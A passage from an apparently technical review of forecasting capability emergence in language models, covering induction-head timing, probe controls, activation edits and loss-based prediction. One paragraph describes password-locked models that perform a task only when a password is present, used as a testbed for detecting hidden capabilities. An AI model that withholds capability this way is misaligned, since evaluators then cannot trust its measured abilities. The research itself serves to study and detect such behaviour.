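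## Controlled sets of runs, including runs where the capability cannot form

Howe's experiments on induction include many runs with the same settings and some in which induction cannot form. Most studies of finished training lack these comparison runs. A warning is also less valuable if a developer could have made the same prediction without it, and for induction, a developer can predict a great deal from the training settings alone.

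### What the settings predict before training begins

The formula of Aoyama and colleagues uses the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence:

step at which induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

In a fit to 35 models, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. Either change doubles the tokens per step, so the total number of tokens still rises.

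The Pythia models processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens. For them the formula gives

e^13.26 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 391 steps,

or roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Howe's measurements of five Pythia runs point to a later date. After 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), the induction score, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.019, and the copying score was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000), they were 0.93 and 9.7 nats.

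Part of the difference comes from how each study dates the event. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to the induction score curve and use the first bend, where the score starts to climb. Howe uses the point where the copying score has reached 2 nats at two measurements in a row. A second formula from Aoyama and colleagues, for the bend in copying accuracy, gives about 450 steps or 0.95 billion tokens for the same settings. Both dates still fall before step 512, when the induction score had barely moved, so the formula probably gives a date at least 100 steps too early for Pythia.

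An error of that size is compatible with the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times, because both times are measured in tokens. The predicted and observed steps are multiplied by the same number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and this alone would produce a high correlation. In a stricter check, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the step for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

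The formula may also fail for very long contexts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a minimal two-layer model takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context takes about four times as long. Their model makes one prediction per sequence, and a longer context only adds wrong items to choose from. In ordinary text, a longer context also adds more predictions and more repetition to each training step. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off while finding the right item keeps getting harder, and some of their runs with large contexts hint at this.

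The training text also helps to predict whether induction will form at all. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the following token was the same only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

### How much the seed changes the date

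Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds at each of six combinations of batch and context size. Induction appeared after an average of about 810 steps at the fastest combination and about 20,300 at the slowest, a 25-fold difference. Within each combination, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16% of the average, so fixing the settings left little to predict about when induction would appear.

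Public checkpoints are too far apart to show whether an internal signal predicts these small differences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which contradicts Howe's statement that public checkpoints offer only one run per setting. But the checkpoints fall at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so if all ten seeds learn to copy between steps 512 and 1,000, nobody can tell which learned first.

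Other capabilities vary far more across seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. They counted a seed as succeeding at the first checkpoint where the right token was the model's top prediction. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at widely different steps. Among the smaller models, some seeds had not succeeded when training ended at step 143,000.

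Larger models also learned this task earlier on average, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no effect on when induction heads form. The two results are compatible if continuing a long string requires more than a working induction head. Even the small models in Baherwani and colleagues' study succeeded early on an easier test, which was to complete a word that had already appeared in the text.

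Some of the apparent randomness comes from the test itself. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task and found that the same model could solve different prompts for one task at different steps. Averaging over many prompts would make each date depend less on any one prompt's wording. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart also leave an error of up to 500 steps in each date.

Seeds differ partly because their starting weights favour different attention heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to label images from examples in its context. They then retrained it from the same starting weights with only one of the second layer's eight heads switched on. Each head could learn the task alone, but the heads learned it at different times, all later than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was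 also the first to become an induction head in the full model.

Singh and colleagues also held parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three interacting parts of the mechanism. One copies the label to the output, a step researchers had often assumed was easy to learn. An alarm based on the previous-token head can therefore predict when the capability will appear only if the other parts form after a fairly regular delay.

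### Equal ranking, unequal warning

Howe's main set consists of 30 two-layer models that differ only in seed. They trained on an artificial language in which each token affects which token comes next and passages repeat after varying distances. The distances vary because a model could otherwise copy from a fixed number of positions back without forming an induction head. An early trial revealed this shortcut in the first version of the language.

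The copying skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared two alarms, one triggered when the previous-token score rose above 0.10 and the other when training loss fell below 2.077.

| | Previous-token score | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the event | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead (steps) | 975 | 50 |
| Shortest lead (steps) | 825 | −25 |

The two alarms ordered the runs equally well, but the previous-token alarm came with about 15% of the way to the event remaining. The loss alarm usually came as the skill appeared, and sometimes afterwards. We would expect this pattern if slower runs follow the same loss curve later.

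Before training, a forecaster who knew the range of dates from earlier runs could predict its midpoint, step 6,525, and would miss by at most 875 steps. Predicting a date 975 steps after the previous-token alarm reduces the largest miss to 150 steps, so the internal signal provides information about each run that the range alone does not.

At least in this language, a lower threshold on the copying score could not replace the internal signal. The score rose slightly before its sudden jump, but the timing of this early rise had a rank correlation of −0.03 with that of the event.

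### How the loss threshold was chosen

Howe fixed the previous-token threshold before scoring the runs. For loss, Howe tried different thresholds with the event dates already known and kept the best one. A developer watching a live run could not do this, so the comparison favours loss in one respect.

In another respect, the comparison may be unfair to loss. If the search for a threshold used rank correlation, the only measure in Howe's original plan, it would have selected the threshold at which loss ranked the runs best, even if a slightly higher one gave much earlier warning. The paper reports only the selected threshold, so loss might have been able to give a useful lead of more than 50 steps.

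However, a threshold high enough to give a very early alarm would rank the runs poorly, and it would probably also set off the alarm in runs where induction cannot form. A model can first lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to follow which. One-layer models can learn this too, so any threshold they reach at this stage would give false alarms. A threshold below that level avoids the problem, but loss reaches it only once copying has started to help.

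A fair comparison would therefore plot lead, rank correlation and false alarms across the whole range of loss thresholds. It could also include rules based on the slope of the loss curve, which might detect the start of the drop sooner than a fixed threshold does.

### Runs that could not learn to copy

Alongside the 30 successful runs, Howe trained 15 in which induction could not form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, and five used one-layer models. The previous-token alarm did not trigger in any of the 15.

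The ten runs without repetition are a weaker test than they seem. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in them anyway, but its score never rose above 0.061. In this language, attending to the previous token helps a model only when a passage repeats, so removing repetition also removed the training pressure to form the head.

The missing test came from the later language that rewards looking one token back, which took three attempts to design. One version was too hard for the models to learn, so training did not push them to form the head. Another contained so much else to learn that induction had not formed by the end of training. The final version produced false alarms in all ten blocked runs, as Howe had predicted, between steps 650 and 4,400.

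The fix was to require both a previous-token score above the threshold and a small rise in the copying score at the same measurement. The copying score alone was also unreliable, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten runs of the new language where induction could form, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

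It is less clear which of the two signs explains the combined rule's success. The previous-token head forms early in this language, so the rise in the copying score probably came second in most runs and determined when the combined alarm fired. In the first language, that rise carried no information about timing. The combined rule may therefore work for different reasons in the two languages, and scoring the copying signal alone in the new one would help settle this. Howe also tested a purely internal alternative, the early rise of the induction head's score. It raised no false alarms and had a rank correlation of 0.988, but its lead was only 550 steps.

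### Whether the previous-token head must form first

The order of construction is itself an assumption, and in the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues it is the other way round. Their model learns to label an item from a list of item–label pairs, and three numbers describe its progress:

- α is how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, which is the job of the previous-token head.
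- β is how strongly the final item attends to the label of the matching item.
- γ is how strongly the model outputs the label it has found.

α, β and γ all start at zero, and each counts as formed when it passes 1/2. Muşat and colleagues prove that γ forms first, then β, then α. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the sequence, so the output already contains a trace of the right label, and the model first learns to use that trace (γ). The first layer also passes on a faint trace of the preceding item, which is enough for the second layer to start learning to match (β). Only then does training push strongly to sharpen the first layer, and α rises quickly.

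The model counts as able to do the task once all three numbers have passed 1/2, so an alarm set to go off when α reaches 1/2 would have a lead of zero. The proof covers a simplified network in which only these three numbers can change and only the final answer counts towards the loss. In all of Howe's 30 main runs, the previous-token alarm came first. But the proof shows that the induction circuit doesn't have to form in that order, so a developer should check the order again for a new kind of model or task.

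### Intervals and tests on new settings

Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set the forecast interval at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell within this interval in all 15 of the other runs. Intervals based on the loss alarm also contained the events, but a developer would have had only about 50 steps of warning.

Those runs all used the same configuration. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on two new configurations, and later tested a revised rule on a third.

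| What changed | Rule | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same type | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe had expected the first two results to be worse, because rules fitted to earlier experiments had failed on new ones. These two results are good evidence that the delay does not depend on one particular language or model width, but no outside group ran or scored the tests.

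### Why the rule became a ratio

The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Both changes also shift the event, so Howe looked at the alarm step as a share of the event step. Across 80 runs, the median share was 0.843, which gives

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

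A ratio does not change under such changes in settings if they only stretch time. Suppose the alarm in a run comes at step a and the capability appears at step e, and new settings make everything take c times as long. The alarm then comes at step ca and the capability at step ce. The gap grows from e − a to c(e − a), but the ratio is still ce/ca = e/a.

| | Original run | Same run at half speed |
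|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| Event | 6,375 | 12,750 |
| Gap | 975 | 1,950 |
| Forecast from a fixed delay of 975 | 6,375 | 11,775 |
| Forecast from the ratio 1.19 | 6,426 | 12,852 |

At half speed, the fixed delay gives a date 975 steps too early, while the ratio is only 102 steps off.

Stretching preserves the ratio for every landmark in a run, including those on the loss curve. A loss alarm 50 steps before an event at step 6,400 has a ratio of about 1.008, which would also stay the same. The constant ratio is therefore useful for forecasting, but it is not evidence that the previous-token head causes the event or determines when it happens. Howe leaves open why the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the event, and suggests that the different things a model has to learn may compete for the same weight updates.

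The interval is where the ratio rule loses much of its practical value. The range from 1.11 to 1.36 covers nearly every ratio in the 80 runs, which makes it safe but wide. After an alarm at step 5,400, the forecast is

1.11 × 5,400 = 5,994 to 1.36 × 5,400 = 7,344,

a window of 1,350 steps. The whole spread between seeds in the main set was 1,750 steps, from 5,650 to 7,400. A developer who had already trained several models with those settings would learn little more from this interval than from the earlier dates, which are available before training starts. The fixed delay gives a much narrower window for the same alarm, from step 6,225 to step 6,525, but only if the speed of training has not changed.

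The ratio rule is more helpful for settings that nobody has tried, because the old range of dates doesn't apply to them. It also gives a minimum notice, which is 594 steps in this example. A narrower range might have been enough in the third test, where the five observed ratios lay between 1.160 and 1.226. The middle half of the 80 runs would give a window of about 300 steps, from 6,243 to 6,545, but would miss half of the events in runs like those. Five successes out of five are weak support for any interval, since the true coverage could still be as low as 55%.

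### Grokking rules that broke when settings changed

Before the work on induction, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Some runs included interventions that changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

In familiar settings, a rule that combined several signals predicted generalisation on new seeds a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. It raised no false alarms on runs that had settled on a wrong solution.

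The same approach failed when Howe fitted rules to ordinary runs and applied them to runs with interventions. In ordinary runs, the overall size of the weights is a good guide to when the network will generalise. But some interventions held the weights at a size at which ordinary runs never generalise, and the networks generalised anyway. The median lead of a rule based on weight size fell to zero, and the combined rule also failed because it used weight size to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice, but it was more prone to false alarms when unsuccessful runs resembled successful ones.

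A developer can add conditions to an alarm to prevent false alarms on the runs used to build it, but the same conditions can make it miss events when the training method changes. Howe partly solved this problem by combining the simple probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier research on why grokking happens, rather than fitted to the new runs. That rule kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events. It was possible only because researchers already understood a good deal about the mechanism.

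Two other failures show that a long lead can be misleading. On the arithmetic tasks, no rule kept false alarms within the 5% cap. Some unsuccessful networks had built the relevant structure but could not use it, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks before generalising. Another signal, which required no knowledge of the right answers, had a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation but gave false alarms on fresh runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of generalisation.

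### Larger models and public checkpoints

The public checkpoints suggest that the order of events in Howe's small models also holds in real language models. In the Pythia runs, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 at step 512, before any sign of copying. In the first generation of OLMo models, it was 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, when the copying score was 0.71 nats. Copying passed the 2-nat standard by 12 billion tokens. Counting OLMo-2, the previous-token head came first in three model families.

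The OLMo result also raises a doubt about the formula based on batch and context size. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because they expected that induction heads had probably formed before its earliest checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens. Yet copying was still below Howe's standard at twice that many tokens. Different definitions of the event may explain some of the discrepancy, since a score can start to rise well before it reaches 2 nats. But the formula also leaves out the learning rate, which changed the timing substantially in Howe's experiments.

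Loss did somewhat better on Pythia than in the controlled set, giving about one checkpoint of real notice, which was more than Howe had predicted. However, Howe again chose the best loss threshold with hindsight, and the previous-token alarm came earlier than loss in four of the five runs. A capability can also fade after a correct forecast that it will appear. Pythia-70M later lost much of the skill, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

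These public runs can't be used to measure false alarms, because the models in all of them learned to copy. The evidence on false alarms comes entirely from small models trained on artificial languages, and it concerns one capability whose main components researchers had already identified. For most capabilities that worry developers, nobody knows of a component that forms first. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, without a matching set of seeds or blocked runs. Howe suggests making blocked runs at larger scales by removing the training data that a capability depends on, though someone would first have to identify that data.

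A cheaper next step would be to use the small Pythia models studied by Baherwani and colleagues. Under identical settings, models trained from some seeds learned to repeat the string of numbers and others never did, so researchers already have negative runs without having to construct them. The successful models learned at widely different steps, so checkpoint spacing is less of a problem than it is for induction. A researcher could choose an alarm rule on half of the seeds and score it on the rest, to see whether any internal signal separates the models that will learn the task from those that won't.

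## Telling an unused capability from an absent one with probes and interventions

Howe's main alarm depends on a known component, the previous-token head, while a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, needs only a task with known answers. But when a probe succeeds at a checkpoint where the model still fails, the model may have a capability it isn't using, have only part of one, or have nothing useful.

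### How a linear probe works

The usual probe is linear. If h is the list of activations at one place in the network, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of one of two labels. To find out whether a model represents grammatical number, for example, a researcher would:

1. Write several hundred prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and label the subject of each as singular or plural.
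2. Run the prompts through a checkpoint and record the activations at the last word.
3. Adjust w and b to match the labels on most of the prompts, without changing the model's own weights.
4. Score the probe on the remaining prompts.

The researcher repeats these steps with a new probe at each checkpoint.

A high probe score has four possible explanations. The model may have the capability. It may have only part of it; choosing between "is" and "are", for example, requires both identifying the subject's number and using it to select the verb. The activations may merely preserve information from the prompt. Or the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples.

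The last two can occur together. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed Pythia-6.9B on questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" The probe was right 86% of the time before the model had been trained, when its weights were still random. Random weights leave traces of both numbers in the activations, so the probe could probably learn a value for each number and compare the two values itself.

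### Controls for the probe

Probing an untrained copy of the model exposes this problem. Only the improvement over that baseline can reflect what training added.

A second control retrains the probe on shuffled labels. If the probe still scores well on new prompts, something is wrong with the test, such as near-duplicate prompts on both sides of the split. But a probe can pass this control even if it can do the task on random weights. He and colleagues' probes for number comparison scored below 56% with shuffled labels, because shuffling removes the simple rule that they had been able to learn.

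Larger probes can learn more by themselves. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore makes the probe larger in stages and checks whether its score improves more on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

A third control doesn't use the model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier on short character sequences from the prompts. If this classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has worked anything out.

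These controls show whether training made the information readable, but not whether the model uses it. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded properties their task didn't require. A failed probe is also weak evidence of absence, because information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

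### Billa's probes

Billa trained probes on the final layer's activations to predict each character of an answer. These are the results for the smallest network at the middle difficulty level, from the last checkpoint before it learned each task.

| Task | Whole answers the network got right | Characters the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 87% |
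| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |

Billa points out that the two columns are scored differently, the probe on each digit and the network on the whole answer. This could account for much of the gap. Sums of two-digit numbers have two or three digits. If a probe gets each digit right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers right. The network's 43% is between these figures, near the lower one.

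The parity result may be even weaker. The answers are "ODD" and "EVEN", and the networks process text one character at a time. A probe that guesses the first letter and then completes the word gets about six in seven letters (86%) right without any information about parity.

The gap on copying is too large for this explanation, because 81% accuracy per digit would still get about 35% of whole answers right. But copying is also the one task where activations that merely carry the input forward contain the answer. Modular arithmetic probably provides the best evidence of the four tasks, since most of its answers have one digit. Billa notes that probes can score well on models with random weights, so the remaining gaps should be compared with a baseline from an untrained model for each task.

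In the smallest network, the probes for addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one. This is some evidence that training had built more than a copy of the input.

Even so, the table provides little evidence about advance notice. On three of the four tasks, the network was already close to the 50% standard, and by definition it passed at the next checkpoint.

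### Information the model holds but does not express

The study by He and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison, because the probe and the model chose between the same two answers. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model's output is correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

| Pythia-6.9B | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 2,000 |
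|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, simple prompts | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Verb agreement, mixed prompts | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

The mixed prompts are the stronger test. In the simple prompts, the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed by detecting any plural noun. In about half of the mixed prompts, the subject and the other noun differ in number, so the probe has to detect the subject's number. A probe given only the words of the simple prompts scored near chance. The researchers also kept prompts with the same subject noun on the same side of the split.

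By step 512, Pythia-6.9B had encoded some of the information that verb agreement requires, but its answers didn't show it yet. They had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the comparison, so the length of the probe's lead is unknown. For "himself" and "herself", the probe's score and the model's rose together, so the probe gave no early warning.

The gap can arise because the model has less freedom than the probe. The last part of the model, called the readout, holds one list of weights for each token. The model prefers "are" to "is" when

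h · (w_are − w_is) > 0.

The probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural, but the model can use only the difference between these two lists. If the activations separate the two cases along a different direction from that difference, the probe can be right every time while the model is at chance.

The readout also takes time to learn. He et al. combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. Pythia-1B's activations at step 256 predicted the next token better with the readout from step 1,000 than with their own, by 1.50 nats on average. However, the test text covered nine languages, and only about 2% of it was English, Pythia's main training language. For English, the best replacement readout improved prediction by only 0.05 nats. In the 6.9B model, no intermediate readout raised verb agreement above chance at step 512, so the activations had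 to change too.

In a separate experiment, the team trained 31-million-parameter models with different readout learning rates. The task was to predict how common the next token would be. With the readout at a quarter of its normal learning rate, the model's own answers caught up with the probe by step 2,048. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, they caught up by step 1,024. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that a probe's lead over behaviour depends partly on a training setting unrelated to the task.

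The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's behavior doesn't always close. On sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe reached 100% by the end of training, while Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb 75% of the time. The right verb was never the model's first choice among all tokens, so if the standard is first-choice accuracy, this probe would have given a false alarm.

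### A signal that is high from the start

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked probes, answers and causal edits across eight training checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, in six Pythia models. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They had to choose between answers in four families of tasks, three of which added a difficulty such as a misleading cue or a strong prior expectation.

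The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward (the lowest figure on the separate test set was 0.982). The models' own answers improved much more slowly. Their AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.97 in the 2.8B model. In the 12B model it rose from 0.52 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, and in the 1B model it levelled off near 0.71.

These probe scores cannot indicate when a capability will appear, because they were at their ceiling from the first measurement. An alarm set at 0.99 would go off at step 1,000 in all six models, including the 1B model, whose answers stayed poor, so the alarms have no order to compare with the order of the events. Xun reports that the probe came first in all 11 cases that fitted the analysis, but no other order was possible, as with RankMe's early minimum.

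It is also unclear whether training produced the scores, because Xun did not measure the models at step 0. A probe by He and colleagues scored 93% on an untrained Pythia-6.9B in a task about which of two people receives an object, so Xun's probes could also score very high on random weights. The results support the claim that a probe could read the information at step 1,000, which is narrower than Xun's conclusion that they strongly support probes as early-warning sensors.

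### Edits along the probe's direction

Xun also tested whether the models used what the probes had found. The edit adds a small step in the probe's direction to the activations and measures how far the right answer's score moves relative to its strongest rival. Edits of the same size in random directions show how much movement to expect by chance. The result is

z = (effect of the edit − average effect of random edits) / standard deviation of the random effects.

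In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so the edit was indistinguishable from a random one. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance. Of the five that did, four were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive result came from the 12B model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. Its effect was at most 0.016 units, about half of that model's typical noise.

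Xun interprets this as a delay between when information becomes readable and when it affects behaviour. But the edits also had no clear effect at the end of training, when the 2.8B model's own answers reached 0.97. That model must have been using some information about the right answer, so this edit can miss information that a model uses. The probe's direction may differ from the one the model relies on, as with verb agreement. A null result at an early checkpoint is therefore not evidence that the capability was absent.

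Xun reports both of the study's preregistered tests as indeterminate, having ruled out lowering the thresholds afterwards. The first tested whether larger models reach their milestones later. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The second tested whether progress through the milestones followed a steady trend during training. Three models showed a significant downward trend, and three showed no clear trend. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 went in the same direction as the main results, but under the rules set in advance, it counts only as weak support.

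Xun also found that in a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, files labelled as different checkpoints held identical weights. Any signal computed from those files would appear constant across them, and the same problem could undermine any study of public checkpoints.

Edits can succeed when researchers choose the direction by its effect on answers. In Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000, He and colleagues removed the eight directions that contributed most to the choice of verb. The model's accuracy on verb agreement fell from 78% to 50%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the activations' size. This is good evidence that the model was using those directions. But the team found them using the final checkpoint's readout, so nobody could have made this edit while the model was at step 1,000.

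*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) dates such changes by matching features across three checkpoints at a time and estimating when each feature becomes causally important for a task. The comparison needs later checkpoints, so this method too dates a feature only in retrospect.

Another kind of edit copies activations from a successful run into a failed one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies them from written-out reasoning into a run in which the model must answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A success shows that the later layers can use the information once they receive it. Most copies failed even in these fully trained models, so one failed copy is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

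### A weak signal and a shifting set of questions

Lam-Muir makes narrower claims, based on a weaker signal. Lam-Muir trained recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before answering, to follow chains of relations between invented entities. There were 40 possible answers, and Lam-Muir ran probes only on questions that a model had not yet answered correctly.

| Probe accuracy | Questions in English-like sentences | Questions in symbols |
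|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Guessing from how common each answer is | 4.8% | 4.6% |

The signal in the symbolic version is small but clear. With sentences, the probe gets only about eight more questions right per thousand than guessing by frequency. In a permutation test, a score that high would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. Lam-Muir concludes that some information about the future answer is present before the model can give it, but does not claim that the model uses this information or has already worked out the answer.

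Lam-Muir calls the curve of probe accuracy over training "not cleanly evaluable" because a question leaves the test once the model answers it correctly. Later checkpoints are therefore tested on a different and probably harder set. Suppose the probe gets 10% right on 50 easy questions and 4% on 50 hard ones, or 7% overall. Once the model learns the easy ones, probe accuracy falls to 4%, even if the model's representation of the hard ones hasn't changed. Tracking a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem, but Lam-Muir could not find a suitable set covering all 40 answers, even across two neighbouring checkpoints.

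The study's behavioural results also show how easily a fast gain can suggest a hidden capability. The model trained on sentences took 13,055 epochs to learn chains of three relations, then only eight more to learn chains of four. It may have built most of the longer skill in advance, or it might equally have learned it quickly once the shorter skill was in place. Lam-Muir leaves the question open.

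### Bringing out a hidden ability

Stronger evidence comes from getting the model to do the task. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary instructions, some of the five runs produced the right image almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Strengthening the internal representation of "blue" and "small" worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, and so did exaggerating the colour in the instruction itself. Neither method worked much earlier, which suggests that they were not simply forcing the right image out of any network.

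The two methods therefore detected a capability that was already present, about 2,000 steps before some runs showed it, rather than forecasting it. Other runs never responded to ordinary instructions, so they had no later event to forecast. An evaluator also didn't need access to the network's activations, because exaggerating the instruction worked equally well.

Park and colleagues traced the delay to the part of the network that processes instructions. When they copied that part from a successful final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints worked from about the same step onward as with the other methods. He and colleagues have since found a related delay at the other end of the network, in the readout of language models.

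### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model or a checkpoint a little further on chosen examples, can also bring out a hidden ability. To test whether it does, researchers need models that they know have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced such models in 2024 in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*. A password-locked model does a task well only when the prompt contains a password, so researchers can check whether fine-tuning restores the skill without the password. However, these models have fully learned the skill they hide, and a method that recovers such a skill may still miss one that is only partly learned.

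The opposite error is to teach the model something new and mistake it for something hidden. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the examples:

excess description length = sum of the losses on each example before training on it − n × final loss on new examples,

where n is the number of examples. Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 0.1. The first drops to 0.1 after five examples and has absorbed 5 × 2.9 = 14.5 bits. The second needs 500 and has absorbed 1,450 bits. The two have the same scores before and after fine-tuning, but the first much more probably had the skill already. (The figures are invented.)

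The measure has a built-in control, since random labels should give a value near zero. It can mislead if the model is also learning how to format its answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also show that one well-chosen example can settle which of many rules applies, which is how a few examples can unlock an existing skill. The theory doesn't give a number of bits at which unlocking a skill becomes teaching a new one. However, Donoway and colleagues report that experiments in a companion paper confirmed that unlocking and teaching follow different patterns as the number of examples grows.

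For a more direct comparison, an evaluator can fine-tune an earlier checkpoint or an untrained model on the same examples. If that model learns the task equally well, the model being evaluated probably learned it from the examples too.

### What to conclude at a checkpoint

If a model fails the ordinary test at some checkpoint, the evaluator should first try better prompts, then light fine-tuning, and use probes and edits only if both fail. Each result supports a different conclusion.

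| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A better prompt brings the model up to the standard | Already present |
| A few examples bring it up to the standard on new questions, but do not do so for an earlier checkpoint | Already present, or so nearly complete that a few examples finish it |
| Prompts and fine-tuning fail, but a probe for an ingredient beats the untrained model, shuffled labels and the text alone | Component present, though perhaps unused |
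| The same, and editing that ingredient changes the answers as predicted, more than random edits do | Component present and in use |
| All of these fail, but the same tests succeed on a later checkpoint or a similar model that has the capability | Probably not yet there |
| All of these fail, and nobody has shown that they can succeed | Undecided |

The two rows about failure differ because a test that has never found the capability cannot show that a model lacks it. During a live training run, there is no later checkpoint on which to validate the test, so the evaluator would need a similar model that already has the capability.

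By this procedure, Park and colleagues' image generators already had the capability at step 6,000. Pythia-6.9B had at least a component of verb agreement at step 512, and fine-tuning that checkpoint on a few sentences would show whether it had more. It remains unclear whether Xun's models had the capability at step 1,000, because the probes have no untrained baseline and the edits failed even where the models could do the task.

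## Predicting from loss and from smaller models

Probes and edits examine one checkpoint of an existing model, but a developer planning a larger model wants to know what it will be able to do before paying to train it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models, because those scores stay near chance. Many later methods therefore base their predictions on loss, which falls smoothly as models get larger.

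### Forecasting the loss, then the score

The usual method has two steps.

1. Train several small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size, training data or compute. One common form is L = L₀ + a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and L₀ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. The formula gives the expected loss of the planned model.
2. Fit a second curve, or map, from loss to the score on a task, and read off the score at the expected loss.

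On its own, the map from loss to test performance gives only a nowcast, because it requires the model's loss, and anyone who can measure that loss could also run the test. Any advance notice comes from the scaling law, which predicts the loss before the model is trained.

The map is still useful because it can apply to models of different sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data and tested on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. Checkpoints from all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a smaller model late in training scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss earlier. A developer can therefore use checkpoints from one training run to predict how models of other sizes will score at a given loss, provided that the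 training data, tokenizer and architecture stay the same.

### How small errors grow

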